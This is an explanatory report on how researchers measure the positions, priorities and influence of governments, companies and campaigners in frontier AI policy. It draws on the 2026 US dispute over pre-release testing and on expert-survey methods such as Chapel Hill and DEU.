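# Measuring Who Wants What, and Who Has Influence, in Frontier AI Policy

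## What is being measured when we ask who wants what in AI policy?

Measuring positions and influence in AI policy means scoring, or at least ranking, what governments, companies and campaigners want from the rules for frontier AI and how far each can shape those rules. Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Political scientists developed most of the methods to study other subjects, chiefly party politics and lawmaking in the European Union. The measurements are useful for planning, since a ministry wants to know which draft could pass and a campaign wants to know whom it might still persuade. Much of that planning rests on guesses. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a project to chart the people and organisations in the field, was motivated by what it describes as the lack of a public resource showing where they stood.

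### A dispute over outside testing

The United States spent much of 2026 arguing about one such rule: whether somebody outside the company must test a frontier model before release, and what should happen if the model fails. In early June President Trump signed an executive order that relied on voluntary checks. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The same week, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law, which Khan (2026) reviewed provision by provision in a commentary of the same title. The blueprint's centrepiece was a compulsory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's testing body. But CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight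 days later Anthropic proposed a regime like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block a model that failed or reverse its deployment.

On 23 July two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as one national standard for audits, transparency and incident reports. According to the summary in PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, the government would also license the auditors, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. In September OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI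 models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal audit mandate. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, and people who had praised the FRONTIER Act in July attacked the draft as weaker.

Suppose someone had to forecast that autumn what rule, if any, Congress would adopt. They would need to know each actor's position (which option it favours), priority (how much effort it will spend on getting that option) and influence (how much difference that effort makes). An actor here is any government, company, association or civil society group whose position is in question. A list of who was for or against regulation would hardly help, since the companies and the sponsors in both parties were all for some federal rule.

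### Position

A position is the policy option an actor favours on one defined issue. OpenAI and Anthropic look like allies on whether outside testing should be compulsory, but like opponents on whether a failed test can stop a release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, a hostile reading of Anthropic's leaked draft, shows how much a comparison can change from one clause to the next. On whether federal law should override state AI laws (preemption), Hashim finds the draft mostly similar to the FRONTIER Act, except that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. The two bills differ outright on licensing auditors, because Anthropic's draft lets auditors certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that such auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and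 least bothersome audit. On company security, escaped models and automated AI research, Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft is the better of the two. Calling the draft "weaker" overall is fair if one weighs the clauses as Hashim does, but that verdict does not measure Anthropic's position on any single clause.

Camps and slogans are even worse guides to what people want. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen sorts American AI politics into ideological groups but warns that knowing someone's group is not enough to know their exact beliefs. Justen's best example is "beat China," a slogan used both by people who want strict controls on chip exports and by people who want to sell the chips freely.

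A second complication is that an actor's stated position, the option it says it favours in public or in negotiation, can differ from its underlying preference, the option it would choose if its choice alone settled the matter. The Anthropic draft shows how hard it is to tell whether the two differ. In June the company publicly favoured letting the government block or reverse deployments. Under the October draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no other agency or official could suspend a model at all. A company spokesperson, quoted in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), said that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework.

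Hashim infers that business interests won out over safety concerns, which is a claim about Anthropic's underlying preferences. The leaked text fits other explanations about as well. Anthropic may have trimmed its proposal to what it thought Congress would pass. Or it may support strong government powers in principle but distrust the people who would hold them now; Hashim describes a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. Some of the gap may also come from imprecise drafting, since Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised a revision. The June framework and the October draft are both stated positions, offered to different audiences, so comparing them shows how Anthropic's statements differ but not what it would choose if the decision were its alone.

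Whether to measure the option an actor will press for or its underlying preference depends on the purpose. The option it will press for matters most for next week's committee session, but predicting whether an ally's support will last after the pressure ends requires knowing its underlying preference.

### Priority

Priority, which political scientists also call salience, is how much an actor cares about an issue compared with others. The evidence for it is the effort the actor will spend on the issue. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, gave an example in the summer of 2026, when he was one of three senators negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that he cancelled a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, because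 he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation. Nothing suggests that he had changed his mind about catastrophic risks, but the issue had become a lower priority for him. By September he was saying that the committee might hold a markup after all.

The definition depends on comparison with other issues. Any lobbyist will say that frontier AI rules are important, but lobbyists' answers begin to differ when they are asked which of five bills they would give up to save one on frontier AI. Endorsements are a poor sign of priority because endorsers give up little to make them. The FRONTIER Act collected plenty of endorsements within a week, but in early September its page on a legislative tracker, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still showed no step beyond its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

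### Leverage and influence

Leverage is what an actor can do, give or withhold to move others on an issue. Cruz's control of his committee's calendar is leverage. AI companies also have leverage because, as Khan points out, a serious evaluation of a frontier model needs access to the model, up-to-date methods and skilled staff, and at present the government has to get much of this from the developers it would be evaluating.

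Influence is the difference an actor makes to the actual decision. An actor can have a lot of leverage and very little influence. Justen judges the "Tech Right", a camp of investors and officials opposed to regulation, to be the strongest AI faction in the Trump White House. In July 2025 its members tried to get Congress to penalise states that regulated AI, and the Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1. That December the camp got an executive order against state AI laws, which needed no vote in Congress. Access to the president helped the camp a lot in the White House but little in the Senate, so a single score for "power" would have misled a forecaster about at least one of them.

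The main difficulty is the word "difference" in the definition, which requires a comparison with a decision that never happened. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements for the FRONTIER Act, credits seven weeks of feedback with narrowing the bill's preemption of state law and sharpening its audit rules. Several advocacy groups that had criticised the first draft agreed that the second was better. This may well be influence, but sponsors like to thank their supporters, and they may have had their own reasons for the changes. An actor can also get what it wants without having any influence, if it was going to happen anyway. Researchers have a formula for estimating influence from an actor's resources, priority and position, but they still can't observe what would have been decided without that actor.

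### The actors

Six kinds of actor recur in AI policy. Governments and their agencies make the rules, and a government usually includes several actors. In the testing dispute, the White House, the Commerce Department and both chambers of Congress all had a part. Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the systems. Chip and cloud suppliers, including Nvidia and Amazon, sell the computing power. Trade associations lobby on behalf of many firms. Civil society groups range from labour unions to specialist advocates such as Encode, whose general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was among the draft's loudest critics. Funders, including venture capital firms and philanthropies, finance many of the other actors. Justen reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $530 million into reducing risks from advanced AI.

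### Four sources of evidence

One method is to ask the actors themselves, but they have a stake in the answer and sometimes a reason not to give one. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent questionnaires about power to twelve senior decision makers in North America and Europe. A public servant working on AI policy replied that they could not answer most of the questions "for ethical, political, safety, and security reasons". A senator said he had little influence over the people he worked with, although the researchers had recruited only people with considerable power over their institutions' strategy. He may have been modest, cautious or accurate. Twelve people are too few to show how common such answers are.

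Researchers can ask informed observers what each actor wants, as political scientists do when they survey experts about where parties stand. But observers may know only what is already public, and may have learned it from one another. For example, Hashim's article on the Anthropic draft relies on Bullock and Calvin for its main criticisms. Stanciuc's report a day later quotes the same two people and cites Hashim, so the two articles are not independent judgements. Observers in a small field also have ties to the actors. Justen discloses working for an organisation that Coefficient Giving funds, and Calvin is plainly a participant.

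A researcher can read an actor's documents to learn what it wants, but the actor writes them for an audience and can leave out the point the researcher needs. Khan notes that the rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability in OpenAI's blueprint depend on the term "severe risk", which the blueprint never defines. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI writes that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, which leaves open what a failed test should lead to.

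Finally, one can watch what the actor does, but the same act can come from different motives. Cruz's cancelled markup looks like a sign of low priority, and his explanation supports that reading, though it would have looked the same from outside if he had lacked the votes.

### An invented example

Real disputes are bad places to learn how a measurement works, because nobody knows the right answer to check it against. An invented one has no such problem. Take a single issue, outside testing before a company releases a frontier model, and draw it as an issue scale: a line from 0 to 100 whose points are concrete policy options. At 0 there is no legal duty to test. At 50 testing is mandatory and the results are public. At 100 no company may release a model without a government licence. Five actors, all invented and none of them modelled on a real organisation, hold these positions:

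| Actor | Position | Where that lies |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Association | 10 | Close to no legal duty |
| Company A | 30 | Some duty, well short of mandatory testing with published results |
| Government | 40 | A little short of mandatory testing with published results |
| Company B | 70 | Beyond published results, short of a licence |
| Campaign Group | 90 | Close to a licence |

Some real proposals are easy to place on the line. The voluntary checks in the June executive order belong at 0, and OpenAI's blueprint belongs near 50. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is harder to place because a company could release a model without a licence, but an official could then suspend it. It belongs in the upper half, but reasonable people could put it at 60 or 80.

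A forecast needs more than the five positions. Their average is 48, almost exactly mandatory testing with published results, but using it as a forecast assumes that all five care equally about the issue and have equal influence. If the Trade Association is busy with a tax bill while the Campaign Group works only on testing, the likely outcome is higher. If no law can pass without the Government, and the Government will accept nothing stricter than its own position, the outcome is 40 at most.

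The example also shows the difference between reliability and validity, which people often confuse. A measurement is reliable if repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same answer. It is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. Suppose the head of Company A gives a speech praising mandatory testing with published results, and twenty experts who heard the speech then place the company at 50. They agree perfectly, so the measurement is highly reliable. It is exactly right as a measure of the company's stated position but wrong by 20 points as a measure of what the company wants, so nobody can judge its validity without first deciding which of the two the survey was meant to measure.

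Now suppose the same experts' estimates range from 0 to 60 and happen to average 30. That average is correct, but another twenty experts might easily average 20 or 45, and for a real company we would have no table of true positions to check the averages against.

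## What have studies of AI policy measured so far?

Researchers have surveyed experts on AI policy several times since 2023, nearly always asking for the experts' own views. A typical question is whether companies should let outsiders test their models before release. Someone trying to forecast a vote in Congress needs a different question, such as where OpenAI stands on compulsory testing. Opinion surveys ask experts what they themselves think or expect, while placement surveys ask them where other people and organisations stand. Ideally, the experts' own preferences would not affect their answers to a placement survey.

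The two can give very different numbers on the same issue. On the invented testing scale, twenty experts might want a rule at 75 on average and still agree that the Government's position is 40. The 75 would then be a poor guide to what could pass.

The four main expert surveys on AI governance all measure experts' own opinions. Some other projects estimate actors' policy positions, but they use documents or public contributions instead of expert surveys.

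### Surveys of experts' own views

In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sent 92 experts a list of 50 safety practices that "AGI labs" might adopt. These are companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues report in *New Survey* that 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society responded. On average 85.2% of respondents supported each practice, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement. Independent audits of models before release had 98% support.

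Company staff agreed most strongly, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. The staff were answering for themselves, so their scores don't show that the companies favoured strict safety practices. Of the 33 respondents who let GovAI publish their names, eleven worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI, so the "AGI labs" average may mostly reflect one company's employees. Agreeing that companies should do something also doesn't imply wanting a law that requires it. OpenAI first backed a federal audit mandate in September 2026, more than three years after the survey. Respondents were also less keen on giving governments advance notice than on most of the other practices. Registering large training runs beforehand ranked 43rd out of 50, and notifying a state actor before deployment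 ranked 46th, while reporting accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs ranked 10th.

GovAI then ran a larger survey with the OECD and the University of Oxford on thresholds, which are points set in advance beyond which a developer must do more to manage risk. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 people in autumn 2024, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements on the same scale from −2 to 2. They agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and disagreed most that AI companies alone should set them (−1.43). They were most divided on whether some thresholds should depend on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model.

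This time the sectors clearly differed. Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree that compute thresholds should be used to pick out systems for closer scrutiny (0.79), while private-sector respondents leaned slightly against (−0.17). There was a similar gap on whether open models, whose weights anyone can download, should have separate thresholds. Private-sector respondents also agreed less strongly, on average, that companies should have to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold.

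That is probably the closest any of these opinion surveys has come to locating one side of a dispute over frontier AI, but it still falls well short. "Private sector" covers any kind of firm, and the group may be tiny. The five private-sector averages the researchers list are all multiples of one-twelfth, as they would be if only twelve people had answered. Schuett and colleagues also warn that asking people how to design thresholds may have suggested that thresholds are a good idea.

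*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports on a smaller European study. In 2024, the researchers ran a Policy Delphi, a series of questionnaires meant to bring out disagreements among experts. They invited 203 people and heard from 29, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second, so the results provide almost no evidence of what companies think.

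Most usefully, Ojanen and colleagues asked experts how desirable a policy was and, separately, how probable. The experts liked the idea of more citizen participation in AI governance, for example, but doubted that it would happen. A forecast that an attractive policy will fail implies either that somebody with influence opposes it or that nobody with influence cares enough to push for it. The researchers didn't ask which explanation applied or who was involved, and a placement survey would have to ask both.

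In the first round, they asked the experts to rank issues by importance. Some replied that ranking was hard and that many options seemed equally important, so the second round used ratings instead. Ratings are easier to fill in, but a respondent can rate every issue as important without showing which ones take priority.

### Forecasts about the power of AI companies

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran the largest and most recent of the four surveys between 30 April and 16 June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Respondents used two sliders from 0 to 100 to predict how widely the ability to build frontier AI will have spread by 2035 and how coherent international AI governance will be. The sliders record forecasts rather than preferences, although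 they look like issue scales. More than 80% of respondents expected governance to be more fragmented than coherent, while 46% expected the ability to build frontier AI to stay concentrated and 54% expected it to spread.

The split depends a good deal on who answered. CFR recruited from its own members and from a network of partner institutes. Of the respondents who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Only 32% of that older group expected concentration. Among the 129 respondents aged 35 to 64, the figure works out at about 57%, so a younger set of respondents would have reversed the main result. Brandt and Segal suggest that some of the disagreement may also have arisen because people understood "diffusion" differently, which is a problem for any survey that uses sliders, including placement surveys.

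The survey's best-known finding is about power outside governments. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that nearly seven in ten respondents think no other kind of nonstate actor will be as powerful in 2035 as the frontier AI labs. They also report that 75% predict a shift in leverage from the state to nonstate actors.

CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, supports a more modest claim. The question was which type of non-state actor would gain the most leverage *from AI*, and an actor can gain the most without ending up with the most. The winning option was "Frontier AI labs and large technology firms", which covers much more than the labs. The other named options were armed groups, criminal networks and civil society, so the companies' win is unsurprising. The 75% figure comes from a question about all non-state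 actors, including criminals and militants.

CFR also defined leverage as independent economic, political or military power, which describes resources more than influence over any particular decision. Respondents didn't compare OpenAI with Anthropic, or either company with the Commerce Department, and weren't asked who would get their way on a given rule. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) came closer to actual decisions by interviewing 17 experts about how industry might capture AI policy.

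### Maps of the actors

Other researchers have started from the actors and what they say. In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, and later published 10,068 responses. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of them closely and used a language model to sort the full set into six "worldviews". Accelerationists, for example, want speed and little regulation, while safety advocates worry most about catastrophic risks. The model excluded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the rest, 16 came from "Big Tech" (a group that included Uber and Lockheed Martin), 249 from smaller technology companies and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society", which included PepsiCo as well as private citizens, governments and trade associations.

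The close reading identified companies' positions on specific issues. Google, Meta and OpenAI all wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Microsoft and IBM put more weight on trust and voluntary standards. Anthropic was unusual among the companies in saying the government should require safety tests if there was evidence of critical national security risks. Meta opposed export controls on open models, while Anthropic wanted them on certain model weights.

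The worldview labels leave out most of this. Anthropic is labeled both a safety advocate and a national security hawk, which doesn't show whether it would accept a licensing regime. Intel is also labeled a safety advocate, partly because it recommended building security features into hardware, though as a chipmaker it could benefit commercially from that. Two language models assigned the same worldview about 85% of the time, which is evidence of reliability, but both could be making the same mistakes. The researchers did correct a few misclassifications by hand.

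All of these positions were stated to an administration that had just ordered the removal of barriers to American leadership in AI, so a company that privately wanted strict rules had good reason not to say so. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) similarly examines the positions of non-state actors on the EU's AI Act.

Mapping AI, a crowdsourced map of American AI policy, puts named people and organisations on common scales. Anyone who knows the field can submit or correct an entry, and the project's team reviews submissions by hand. An entry can include the actor's general stance on regulation, when it expects artificial general intelligence, how dangerous it thinks AI is and what type of influence it has. The scores for stance, timeline and risk are weighted averages that give actors' submissions about themselves more weight than outsiders' observations.

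That weighting makes sense for some beliefs, such as when a chief executive expects artificial general intelligence, because the executive knows this best. It's much riskier for a position on a bill, because the actor has the strongest reason to misstate its view. Company A from the invented example wants 30 but praises a rule at 50. Suppose three outsiders correctly put it at 30, the company submits 50, and its submission counts as much as three outside ones. The average is then 40, which matches neither its real position nor its stated one. The weighting also makes scores hard to compare, because an actor that submits nothing is scored entirely by others, while another actor's score may be mostly self-description.

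Another problem is that each actor gets only one stance. The sample entry for Anthropic, "Moderate (mandatory safety evals + transparency)", fits the framework Anthropic published in June 2026 and would probably also fit the draft bill that leaked in October, though the two differ on who can block a release. The influence field holds types such as "Builder" and "Narrator", which describe how an actor might have influence but not how much.

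Mapping AI is still in a pre-launch test version, and its team says openly that it aims to build a coordinated policy agenda before 2028. Actors who dislike that agenda may not submit. Bloomberg Government's *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* (2026) introduces an interactive chart of the companies, lobbyists and money behind the fight over American AI rules.

The most ambitious recent comparison of governments is *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), published by the think tank CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe) with support from two of its members, Amazon and Microsoft. Its single author used laws, plans and court cases to place China, the United States, the EU and a group of "middle powers" such as Britain and Japan on a chart of state control over AI (vertical axis) against the concentration of private power (horizontal axis). The chart shows China with strong state control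 and dispersed private power. The AI Act moves the EU towards strong state control and concentrated private power. American federal policy changed so much that the report describes three versions of it between October 2023 and July 2025, the last of them closer to China's. The axes have no numbers and nobody else repeated the placements, so we can't tell whether a second author would have made the same ones.

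The vertical axis has a deeper problem, because CERRE's definition of state control combines willingness with ability, or, in this report's terms, position with leverage. A government that wants to control AI but can't ends up in the same place as one that could but won't. A negotiator would want to tell them apart, since the first might welcome a treaty that gave it more control and the second would resist. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which compares the policies of eight jurisdictions, avoids this problem by keeping computing power and economic size out of the policy score. But it scores adopted policies, which are often compromises that no single actor wanted.

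### The nearest thing to a placement survey

The closest study to a placement survey so far is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies in six areas, using the same evidence organised under 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Its index has several things a placement survey needs: named actors, a panel of experts and the same evidence for everyone.

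But the panel judged how responsibly each company behaves, not what it wants from the law. One indicator covers companies' involvement in shaping AI safety laws, but the experts graded whole areas, and this indicator shares its area with nine others, including whether a company publishes its system prompts and whether it filled in the Institute's questionnaire. Readers therefore can't infer a company's position on legislation from its grade. The Institute also keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

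The index does compare what companies say with what they do. The Future of Life Institute reports that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and their stance on legislation. It also finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. This is useful evidence that stated commitments can mislead, but it went into the grades, so it can't test them. A test would check whether the grades predicted what the companies did next.

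The choice of panel also matters. The Institute says it picked experts without conflicts of interest, yet one of the seven is Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, the group whose general counsel attacked Anthropic's draft bill. Revanur may judge safety practices fairly, but in a placement survey it would be worth checking whether advocates place their opponents further away than other experts do. The field is small, and its studies share experts. Robert Trager, another panelist, co-wrote the thresholds study and was a named respondent to GovAI's 2023 survey, so agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks.

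Researchers have studied priorities even less. In a consultation published by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025), civil society organisations ranked ten measures for governing AI. Regular independent scientific reports came seventh with a score of 4.21, and regular high-level summits came last with 3.16. All ten measures had come through earlier rounds as priorities, so the groups had to choose between things they wanted. But the groups reported their own priorities, and the scores are averages across all of them. The options were also all about AI, so the ranking can't show whether a labour union would give up AI testing to save a bill on wages.

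*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) used language models instead of human judges. It had the models play particular stakeholders and classify a bill as beneficial or harmful to them. These classifications are only positive or negative, so they don't place stakeholders on an issue scale.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a survey in which a panel of experts places named governments, companies and campaign groups on a defined scale for a frontier AI issue. The table lists the main studies. A dash means the study had no check against what actors did.

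| Study | Source of the judgements | Quantity measured | Check against behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues (2023) | 51 experts | Their own views on 50 company practices | — |
| Schuett and colleagues (2025) | 166 experts | Their own views on thresholds | — |
| Ojanen and colleagues | 29 European experts | How desirable and how probable they think policies are | — |
| Brandt and Segal | 362 respondents, mostly in North America | Forecasts for 2035, including who gains leverage | — |
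| Carvão and colleagues | 10,068 public comments | Stated positions and worldviews | — |
| Mapping AI | Actors themselves and outside contributors | General stance, beliefs and type of influence | — |
| CERRE | One author | State control and private power in each jurisdiction | Laws and court cases are the evidence; no separate test |
| Future of Life Institute | Seven experts | Grades for companies' safety practices | Compares companies' statements with their conduct |
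| Renaissance Numérique | Civil society organisations | Their own priorities within AI governance | — |

The last column is empty for seven of the nine studies. No study combines a panel of experts with the positions of named actors. The only measure of priority comes from the actors themselves, and it covers no company or government. On influence, the studies provide Mapping AI's type labels and forecasts about whole classes of actor, but no estimate of how much difference any actor made to a decision.

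## How do you ask experts where an actor stands?

Since 1999, political scientists have asked informed people to place named actors in European politics on defined scales. Nobody has yet done this for frontier AI. There are two well-established methods. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey sends a short questionnaire to a large number of academics, while the Decision-making in the European Union project (DEU) uses long interviews with a few people who followed a particular law closely. The questionnaire is cheap to run and shows how much experts disagree, but the interviews are better for finding out what a dispute over one clause is about. A survey that places actors on AI testing would need elements of both.

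### A short questionnaire for many experts

In the seventh and latest Chapel Hill wave, run in the autumn of 2024, 609 political scientists placed 279 parties in 31 countries (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025, *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*). There were about 20 experts per country, and each rated only their own country's parties.

The core questions have kept almost the same wording throughout. *Measuring party positions in Europe* (Bakker, de Vries and colleagues, 2012) gives the 2010 version. Experts rated each party's leadership from 1 (strongly opposed to European integration) to 7 (strongly in favour), according to the general position it "took over the course of 2010". For economics, they were first told that parties on the left want an active government, while parties on the right want lower taxes, less regulation and a leaner welfare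 state. They then placed the party on a scale from 0 (extreme left) through 5 (centre) to 10 (extreme right).

The integration question is worth copying because it specifies whose position the expert should report and for which period. Without the word "leadership", one expert might describe a party's ministers and another its members. An AI company raises the same problem, since its chief executive, lobbyists and researchers may all want different rules. The date matters at least as much. Anthropic's June framework and its October draft bill would get different scores on who can block a model, so experts thinking of different months would seem to disagree about the company.

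The word "took" is less helpful, because it covers both what a party says and what it does. Bakker and colleagues count this as an advantage of expert surveys, because an expert can draw on a party's manifesto, its campaign and its conduct in parliament. That is reasonable for parties whose speeches and votes mostly agree. But if a company praises audits in public and lobbies against them in private, some experts will report the praise, some the lobbying and some a point in between, and the average won't show which they reported.

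A separate question covers priority. *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey* (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2020), the codebook for the previous wave, lists four measures for European integration: the party's position, how important the issue is to it, how divided it is, and how blurred its position is. The last three run from 0 to 10. A party can score 4 on position, the neutral point, because it is united behind a neutral line, divided, or deliberately vague, and the other measures help to distinguish these cases.

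To measure importance, a survey of AI actors should ask how much effort each actor puts into an issue. The Chapel Hill researchers ask about the issue's weight in a party's *public* stance, which is a fair guide to what parties care about because they compete for votes. But companies can lobby hard on a clause they never mention in public.

Chapel Hill also has a simple rule for which parties to include. In 2019 a party qualified if it had won at least 3% of the vote in the last national election or elected at least one member to the national or European parliament. AI policy has no elections to base such a rule on, so the researcher has to decide which of several hundred companies and groups to list. Long lists are risky because experts know less about minor actors. Bakker and colleagues found in 2010 that experts placed parties with small vote shares less reliably, and the same is probably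 true of small campaign groups.

The questionnaire also works for a single subject. The *Environmental Politics Expert Survey* asked 285 experts in the summer of 2024 to place parties in 25 European countries on environmental scales. That is much closer in scope to a survey on frontier AI, although it placed parties rather than firms.

### Long interviews about one law

A party's general view of European integration changes slowly, so a specialist can report it from memory. Positions on a single clause of a bill are harder to know. In the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws, governments rarely vote against each other openly. Bicchi and Arregui (2025) point out in *Interview-based datasets for quantitative research on the Council of the EU* that voting records may therefore badly understate how much governments disagree. The DEU researchers instead interview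 people who know the negotiations closely, many of them public officials.

The interviewer starts by asking what the actors disagreed about. A testing bill might involve three disputes: whether testing is compulsory, who licenses the auditors, and whether the federal rule overrides state laws. Each becomes a separate issue with its own scale. The interviewer leaves out any clause that everyone accepted, however important, because the actors' positions on it don't differ.

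For each issue, the expert then names the actors who wanted the most extreme outcomes in either direction. Their positions become 0 and 100, and the expert places everybody else between them by political distance, meaning how far apart the negotiators consider the options to be. Political distance can differ a lot from distance in days or dollars. Suppose the dispute is over how long a company must wait between handing over a model for testing and releasing it, and the actors want 0, 30, 60 and 180 days. On a scale based on days, 30 days would be at 17 and 60 days at 33. But an expert might explain that companies need a month to prepare a launch anyway, whereas a two-month wait would make them miss a release cycle. In that case, 30 days might belong at 10 and 60 days at 70.

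Setting the endpoints this way makes the scores relative to the particular dispute. In the invented testing example, the Trade Association stands at 10 and the Campaign Group at 90, and no actor wants either extreme option. A DEU interviewer would stretch the scale so that these two actors stood at 0 and 100. Subtracting 10 from each position, dividing by 80 and multiplying by 100 gives the others' new scores: 25 for Company A, 37.5 for the Government and 75 for Company B. The order and relative distances stay the same, so the new scores work just as well for forecasting this one decision, but they don't work for comparing disputes. A score of 75 in a dispute over small print might be a milder position than a score of 20 in a dispute over licensing. If a new group arrived demanding a licence for every model, every actor's score between the endpoints would change, although nobody had changed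 their mind.

The interviewer also asks how high a priority each issue is for each actor, again from 0 to 100. A score near 100 means the actor would use almost everything it has to get its way, so this question comes much closer to measuring effort than Chapel Hill's question about public stance does.

The interviewer next asks what happens if the actors fail to agree. Often the existing law stays in place, but the answer isn't always obvious. If Congress passes no federal rule on AI testing, state laws continue to apply. A company that dislikes those laws might accept a stricter federal rule than it would otherwise want, and a forecaster who assumed that "no deal" meant "no rules" would misjudge how long the company would hold out. On the stretched version of the invented scale, having no legal duty would be at −12.5, beyond the most extreme actor, so the interviewer would have to extend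 the line to show it.

Finally, the expert has to give a reason for every number. A reason like "The Government is at 40 because it offered to make testing compulsory but refused to publish the results" can be checked with a second expert or against a document, unlike "It feels like a 40". The reasons also show when two experts have answered different questions, one about a company's speeches and the other about its lobbying.

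Interviewing experts takes a lot of time. For the second version of the data, DEU II, Robert Thomson and colleagues held 349 interviews averaging 78 minutes, or about 450 hours in total. The interviews covered 331 issues in 125 legislative proposals, with fewer than three interviews per proposal. The third version covers 141 proposals and 363 issues from 1999 to 2019, according to the *Datasets* page of BACES, a Barcelona research centre involved in the project. Bicchi and Arregui put the total for that version at 494 interviews.

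The DEU method's main statistical weakness is that it uses so few experts per law. A Chapel Hill researcher with 20 respondents can at least calculate how much their answers vary. DEU researchers check each interviewee's answers against documents and other interviewees, but Bicchi and Arregui conclude that nobody can quantify confidence in interview data. They also warn that outsiders struggle to repeat the work, partly because sharing transcripts raises ethical problems. An error by one well-placed official could therefore remain in the data for years.

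### Reading first and interviewing second

Researchers can save time by doing most of the work from documents. The EMU Positions dataset, which Wasserfallen and colleagues published in 2019, records the positions of 28 governments and six EU institutions on 47 issues in the fights over eurozone reform between 2010 and 2015. According to Bicchi and Arregui, the team went through about 5,000 sources before interviewing anyone, and so needed fewer meetings.

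The American dispute over AI testing suits this approach fairly well because bills, blueprints and press statements are public. A researcher could draft most of the positions in a few weeks, then use the interviews to fill gaps, such as what an actor would accept in place of its first choice. Bicchi and Arregui caution, however, that the method depends on press reports and may work only for heavily covered subjects. The press covers AI heavily but unevenly, with much more on who may block a model than on the rules for licensing auditors. Anthropic's October draft is available as evidence only because Politico obtained it.

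Reading the documents first can also bias the interview. If the researcher shows an expert a provisional score of 50 and asks whether it looks right, many experts will agree or move it only a little. It is safer to get the expert's own number before showing the documents and asking about any difference. This makes the interview longer, but it keeps the expert's answer independent of the researcher's reading.

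### DEU-IV and the AI Act

The newest version of DEU covers the period in which the EU wrote its AI Act. Bicchi and Arregui (2026), in *DEU IV*, moved the focus from the Council to the 2019–2024 European Parliament. They interviewed 119 policy experts and also used documents and amendments. The dataset maps the Parliament's party groups, the Commission and the Council on 113 controversial issues, before negotiation and at the final outcome.

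The data files are embargoed and their public record doesn't list the laws they cover, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the AI Act is included. If it is, the data could show where each party group stood on some of the Act's disputed points, but not where OpenAI, Google or a consumer group stood, because the only actors covered are party groups and EU institutions.

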